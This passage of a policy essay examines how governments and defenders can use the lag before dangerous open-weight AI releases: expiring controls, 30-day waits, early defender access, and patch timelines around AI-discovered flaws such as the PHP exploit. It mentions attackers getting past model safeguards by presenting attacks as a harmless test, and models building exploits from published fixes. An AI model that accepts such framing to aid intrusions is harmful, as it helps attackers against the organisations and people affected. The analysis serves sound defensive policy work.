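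The expiry date matters because most first alarms would probably be false. Suppose 2 in every 100 models are dangerous, and the first test catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of every 100 models, it would flag an average of 1.8 dangerous ones and 4.9 harmless ones, so about 73 per cent of the orders would be mistakes.

If the second test is independent and has the same error rates, officials will confirm orders against about 1.6 dangerous models and 0.2 harmless ones. Most of the permanent controls will be correct, and a mistaken order that the second test overturns will last at most 90 days. But the second test will also wrongly clear some dangerous models that the first one caught, which in this example doubles the average number that get through, from 0.2 to about 0.4 per hundred models.

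Officials could undermine the expiry date by repeatedly renewing the same order. The law could allow only one renewal and require new evidence for it.

### A fixed wait before publication

A waiting period gives officials more warning without changing their response time. The developer notifies the government, gives testers access to the model and keeps the weights private for a fixed number of days. The wait ends automatically unless the government acts, and it can end early if the tests go well.

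The wait can start without anyone certifying a danger, but someone has to decide which models are covered. If developers decide by comparing their own models with a size threshold, they can game the threshold here too. Regulators would need the power to inspect training records and to add a smaller model that did unexpectedly well in tests. An appeal would mainly be useful against a decision to add a model or extend the wait, because the basic wait would end before most courts could hear a case.

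The wait has to be long enough for testing, a decision and compliance. AISI and CAISI took seven days to publish partial results for Kimi K3, and CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. If an official took one day to sign an order and the developer took another to obey it, the whole process would take nine days with the Kimi K3 testing time and 24 with the GLM-5.2 testing time. A 30-day wait would leave six days to spare in the slower case.

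A developer might avoid the wait by uploading the weights without announcing the model. To prevent this, the law can make it an offence to publish a covered model without 30 days' notice. That would work on a company with staff and assets in the country, but not on an anonymous uploader.

A waiting period mostly delays harmless models. If developers release 12 harmless covered models a year, a 30-day wait delays them by 360 days in total. A temporary control that wrongly stops 5 per cent of them for 90 days delays them by an average of 54 days in total. The real difference would be smaller, since developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai already give some notice. Defenders who need a new model would also have to wait, although officials could give them early access, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

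### Eleven days under each design

Moonshot gave 11 days' notice before publishing Kimi K3's weights, and AISI and CAISI reported on day 7. For a hypothetical case in which they found the model dangerous and China's government wanted to stop the release, the table again allows one day to sign an order and one day to comply.

| Design | What happens | Are the weights still private after day 11? |
|---|---|---|
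| Pre-written rule triggered by a closed model | The rule is in force before Moonshot announces K3 | Yes, because K3 fails the test |
| Pre-written rule triggered by K3's own results | An official certifies the results on day 8 and the rule binds on day 9 | Yes, with two days to spare |
| Interim duty to register | Moonshot registers by day 11 | No |
| Interim duty to get an ordinary Chinese export licence | The two reviews take until at least day 63 | Yes |
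| Temporary control effective at once | An official signs the order on day 8 and it binds on day 9 | Yes, until it lapses or officials confirm it |
| Temporary control with 30 days' notice, as for drugs | The order can't take effect before day 38 | No, it is 27 days late |
| 30-day waiting period | Testers report on day 7 and officials have 23 days to respond | Yes, until at least day 30 |

Several of these results depend on the tests taking only a week. If they had taken 22 days, an order based on them would have become binding on day 24, almost two weeks after people could download the weights. The ordinary licence, the waiting period and the rule triggered by a closed model would still have kept the weights private, because they don't require officials to finish testing K3 before publication day. Shorter notice would cause the same problem. Z.ai gave only three days' notice for GLM-5.2,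 which is too little even for a one-week test.

If China's draft catalogue had been in force in July, K3 would have needed a licence because of its size. But if officials had actually granted such licences on filing, Moonshot could still have published on day 11.

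## What else can the warning time be used for?

Defenders can use the months before a dangerous open-weight release to fix the weaknesses it would help attackers exploit. They have made the most visible progress in computer security, where Anthropic and OpenAI give selected defenders early access to closed models. But AI has sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. In 2026, researchers took 12 days to find a way to break into servers that run PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. Developers needed another 71 days to release a fix for the flaws, and somebody tried to use them four days before the fix came out.

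### The adaptation buffer

Proposals to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists often resemble nuclear non-proliferation. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, for example, proposed tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and adding safeguards to keep models capable of catastrophic misuse out of the wrong hands. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued against this approach in her 2025 reply, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

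Toner agrees that such models may be coming and that somebody would try to misuse them, but she objects that keeping them scarce gets harder every year. The best model in the world costs more to train each time, so a government that only wants to watch the frontier can track a few huge computing clusters. But once one developer reaches a given level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Helping a beginner attack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability, so as that cost falls, a government trying to restrict it would have to watch more and more people.

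She compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large plot of land had enough in the soil. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that even real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and that they were enforceable partly because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

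Toner proposes instead treating the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. To prepare for hacking, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best AI models into widely used security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Much of this doesn't require AI. Governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities sooner or by delaying their spread.

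The idea predates her name for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. The paper recommends adaptation alongside controls on spread, which become less practical as more developers can build advanced models.

AISI describes the lag of four to seven months it measured in hacking skills as "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models. It repeats the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to get basic security right and to use AI in defence.

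### Early access for defenders

Defenders can also use the warning time to fix software flaws. For example, a closed model could find a flaw in a web browser, and the browser's developer could write a fix for users to install. When an open-weight model with the same skill comes out six months later, the flaw is already fixed. This works only if defenders have the closed model well before attackers get an equivalent.

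Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to the security blog infosecge, Anthropic offered selected companies $100 million in credits to use the model and set aside another $4 million for open-source work.

OpenAI gave more people access. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and expanded it in April to thousands of identity-checked individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). The most trusted users got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can analyse compiled programs without their source code. Later that month, OpenAI opened the programme to vetted federal, state and local agencies. Its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, said defence should not be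 just for "the Fortune 50", according to Gold's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (2026). Wider access is more likely to help an ordinary hospital, but it also gives more people a chance to misuse the model or leak what they find.

The companies' results look impressive. Help Net Security reports that by April, OpenAI's Codex Security tool had helped fix more than 3,000 flaws rated critical or high. In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber and credited it with finding 81 new flaws in Firefox. OpenAI also scanned the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, and prepared patches for 948 potential problems for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a CyberScoop report that the software's owners had patched everything OpenAI reported.

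These figures come from OpenAI, which sells the tools. They also don't show how many flaws remain, and an attacker may need only one.

### How long repairs take

Preparation has its own response time, which is the time it takes to find a flaw, write a fix and get people to install it. If this is longer than the warning time, an open-weight model can still exploit the flaw on some systems.

The PHP case gives unusually exact dates for the first two stages. Calif, a small security company working with OpenAI, began examining PHP on 30 July 2026 and found an exploitable flaw on 11 August, according to *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* in Tom's Hardware. The PHP Foundation had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but could not find a way to exploit or fix it. The fix required major changes to PHP's engine. Developers planned to release it on 22 October, then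 moved the release to 21 October because details had leaked.

Administrators still had to install the fix. According to GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026), they had to upgrade every server and every packaged copy of PHP that handled web requests, then restart them. Some packaged copies would keep installing the old version until somebody edited their settings. PHP's developers made no official release for PHP 8.1 and older versions, but they published source code that others could use to repair them.

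Suppose the number of vulnerable servers halves every *h* days after a fix comes out. After *t* days, the share still vulnerable is 2^(−t/h). Finding and fixing the PHP flaw took 83 days. If the lag is counted from the start of Calif's work, a four-month lag would therefore leave about 39 days to install the fix, and a seven-month lag would leave about 130. The table uses two invented values of *h*.

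| Vulnerable servers halve every | Still vulnerable after a 4-month lag | Still vulnerable after a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 41% | 5% |
| 90 days | 74% | 37% |

*php2shell*, an article from the security company Hacktron, notes that old software, limited staff and the need to avoid downtime leave some servers vulnerable for months or years.

Emergency measures can help in the meantime. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, switched on protection against the PHP attack about nine hours before the public announcement. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. But a filter may miss some versions of an attack, and a public service can't stay offline for months.

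### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Some of the biggest technology companies and open-source projects used to report a couple of dozen critical flaws a month between them. They now report about 600 in a typical month, according to an Epoch AI count cited in Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026). The security company Wiz said one researcher using AI did in a week what used to take a specialist team several months, according to Head Topics' *AI Accelerates PHP2Shell Exploit Discovery and Defense*.

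Repairs have not sped up nearly as much. OpenAI said in June that its models found flaws faster than defenders could fix them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026). OpenAI has a commercial interest in this claim because it also sells tools for writing fixes, but the PHP dates support it. Sundararajan points out in *Black October* that volunteers did much of the PHP repair.

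More reports can slow repairs if the same few people have to read them all. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme in which security engineers check AI findings before passing them to a project's maintainers, then help write and test the patches.

Maintainers don't have to treat every report as equally urgent. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, said attackers have historically used only 5 to 6 per cent of known flaws and that he saw no sign of this share rising, according to UA.News' *OpenAI model helped identify a PHP vulnerability*. At that rate, attackers would use 30 to 36 of the 600 flaws reported each month. But Daniel said the time between a flaw being publicly demonstrated and appearing in attack tools had fallen from a month or two to hours or days. Defenders therefore have to work out quickly which flaws attackers are likely to use.

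A fix can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to see what was wrong. Epoch AI tested this by giving GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and the public code changes made since its release. The model built a working attack on all six Firefox releases from 17 September to 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours and about $1,000, according to iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The attack could have stolen files from the computer of anyone who visited the attacker's web page.

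An attacker can therefore exploit some flaws with a weaker model than the one that found them. The open-weight model only has to analyse the repair, and defenders may have hours rather than months to install it. Epoch's attack also needed a second flaw that nobody had published, which GLM-5.3 found by itself each time. By then, some defenders had had access to Mythos Preview for more than five months, but the flaw was still in Firefox. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, fixed it on 27 October after a warning.

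Epoch's attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. Epoch recommends delivering fixes to users sooner after publishing them, and publishing fixes separately if an attacker could combine the flaws they reveal.

### Which models were behind "Black October"?

Five major security problems became public between 16 and 23 October 2026, and security specialists nicknamed the month "Black October". Calif found its PHP flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, and exploited it with an unreleased OpenAI model, according to DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites*. Wiz, which belongs to Google, made its own discovery with Google's models. The release of GLM-5.3's weights on 4 September therefore doesn't explain these two discoveries.

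Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* lists what attackers did with the five problems.

| Problem | Models linked to the discovery | Attacks known two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | Two closed OpenAI models; Google's models | Attempts from 17 October; attackers took over 24 firewalls |
| GitLab, a service for managing code | Closed models, according to Hacktron | None reported |
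| Brotli, Google's compression software | Possibly GPT-6 Cyber | Confirmed, with few details |
| Plex Media Server | None named | Confirmed |
| eMudhra's keys for certifying websites | None named | None confirmed |

Plex released its fix in early August. On 20 October, more than ten weeks later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaws to its list of those under attack. Attackers were presumably still finding servers whose owners hadn't updated them.

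Cloudflare counted millions of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws, but confirmed break-ins were much rarer. Hacktron suspected this was partly because open-weight models couldn't get the exploits to work. It gave five models an exploit that worked on one PHP server and asked them to adapt it to another. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in three and a half hours for about $100, and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six hours for $131. GLM-5.3 got an exploit working on a local copy but failed against the real target after 20 hours. The other two open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never completed the first step.

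The main experiment used a single target, with one reported result per model, so it can't show how large the gap is. Nobody has established which model, if any, the real attackers used. The security firm Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the server used in the firewall attacks, but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

In a separate campaign, hackers used closed models from Anthropic and SpaceX and a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot to largely automate attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America, according to a report cited by Mother Jones. They got around some safeguards by presenting the attacks as a harmless test. It is unclear whether they ran Moonshot's model on their own machines.

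October's disclosures are therefore good evidence of how slowly people repair software, but weak evidence of the danger of open weights. Tests of GLM-5.3 are more relevant to that danger. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so confirmation from AISI or CAISI would be useful. If the result holds, the buffer for this skill lasted just under five months.

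### Lambert's second thoughts

A few weeks before the disclosures, Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. In his view, GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview's hacking skill, and more than a month after GLM-5.3's release there was little public evidence of new harm. He expected an open release of Mythos to cause more security incidents, but no sudden jump in risk.

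On 30 October, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but was nervous about it, and stressed that he isn't a security expert. He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability without predicting disaster.

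Lambert still sees a big difference between technology companies working overtime and public infrastructure going down. He points out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone using Epoch's Firefox exploit, for instance, would also have to get people to visit the malicious page.

What happened in October doesn't refute his original claim, since closed models found the PHP flaws. But the claim leaves out the buffer, the five months defenders spent using Mythos Preview to look for flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers would have had the model before defenders repaired any of the flaws they found in that time. A quiet September might mean that the danger was always modest, or that the repairs worked. Researchers could learn more by running GLM-5.3 against the April and September versions of the same software and counting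 how many of each it can break into.

### Where preparation is harder

Browsers are among the easier things to protect because their developers can send updates to users directly. Security cameras, door controls and heating systems are much harder to protect. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a security vendor's warning that organisations often don't know which of these devices they own and rarely update them. A hospital could patch all its computers within a week and still be exposed through equipment it bought ten years ago.

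Fixing flaws also addresses only part of what a model can do for a criminal. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most attackers aren't held back by any single task. A private model without safeguards could help them break in, stay hidden, move through a network and write the malicious software they need. Better monitoring and tested backups would help against this, but each organisation has to set them up itself.

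Biological misuse is an even harder problem. Toner, who says she is no expert and is only offering a sketch, suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens. Screening is probably the closest of these to a software patch, because a supplier that refuses a dangerous order protects everyone. But it fails if the buyer can find a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

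The other measures depend on factories, laboratories and clinical trials, so AI can speed up only some of the work. Defenders of software can also create a working attack and then design a defence against it, but they can't safely do this with a pathogen. General measures such as masks and outbreak monitoring avoid this problem because nobody has to know the pathogen in advance.

In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that could help beginners make known pathogens, since OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. In 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. This doesn't establish that GLM-5.2 could help someone make a weapon, but developers' safeguards won't provide much extra time.

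### Preparation and rules together

Preparation's big advantage over a rule is that it works no matter who publishes the model. A repaired hospital network is safer from a Chinese open-weight model, a stolen American one and a misused closed one. It stays safer even if a court strikes the rule down.

Rules are still necessary even with preparation. Toner supports limited delays to open releases and objects mainly to attempts to prevent access indefinitely. She warns that if AI advances very quickly, the buffer may be too short or the repairs too difficult to avoid huge damage. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window" and asks governments to pay for better defences and to set security requirements for developers, hosting companies and users.

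How much a delay helps depends on how fast people are making repairs. If the number of vulnerable servers halves every 30 days, a 30-day wait before publication halves the number still exposed on release day. If it halves every 90 days, the same wait reduces the number by about a fifth. Waiting does nothing for equipment that nobody is updating. A rule is therefore most useful where defences are improving but won't be ready in time, as may be true of biology.

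Governments can be slow to prepare, too. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure AI risk were delaying preparations in June. After the PHP disclosure, Greg Brockman suggested that governments might have to repair vulnerabilities on other people's servers. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes OpenAI's longer-term idea of continuously scanning the whole internet and either alerting owners or patching their systems. A government would probably need a new law to change private servers without permission, and passing one could take longer than the open-closed lag.

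Restricting open weights can also make preparation harder for defenders outside the early-access programmes. Some security researchers complain that the limits on OpenAI's defensive tools already put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA. Hugging Face ran into similar limits when it investigated the July attack. A government that delays open releases would need to give many more defenders access to closed models, or the delay would also slow some of the people trying to make repairs.
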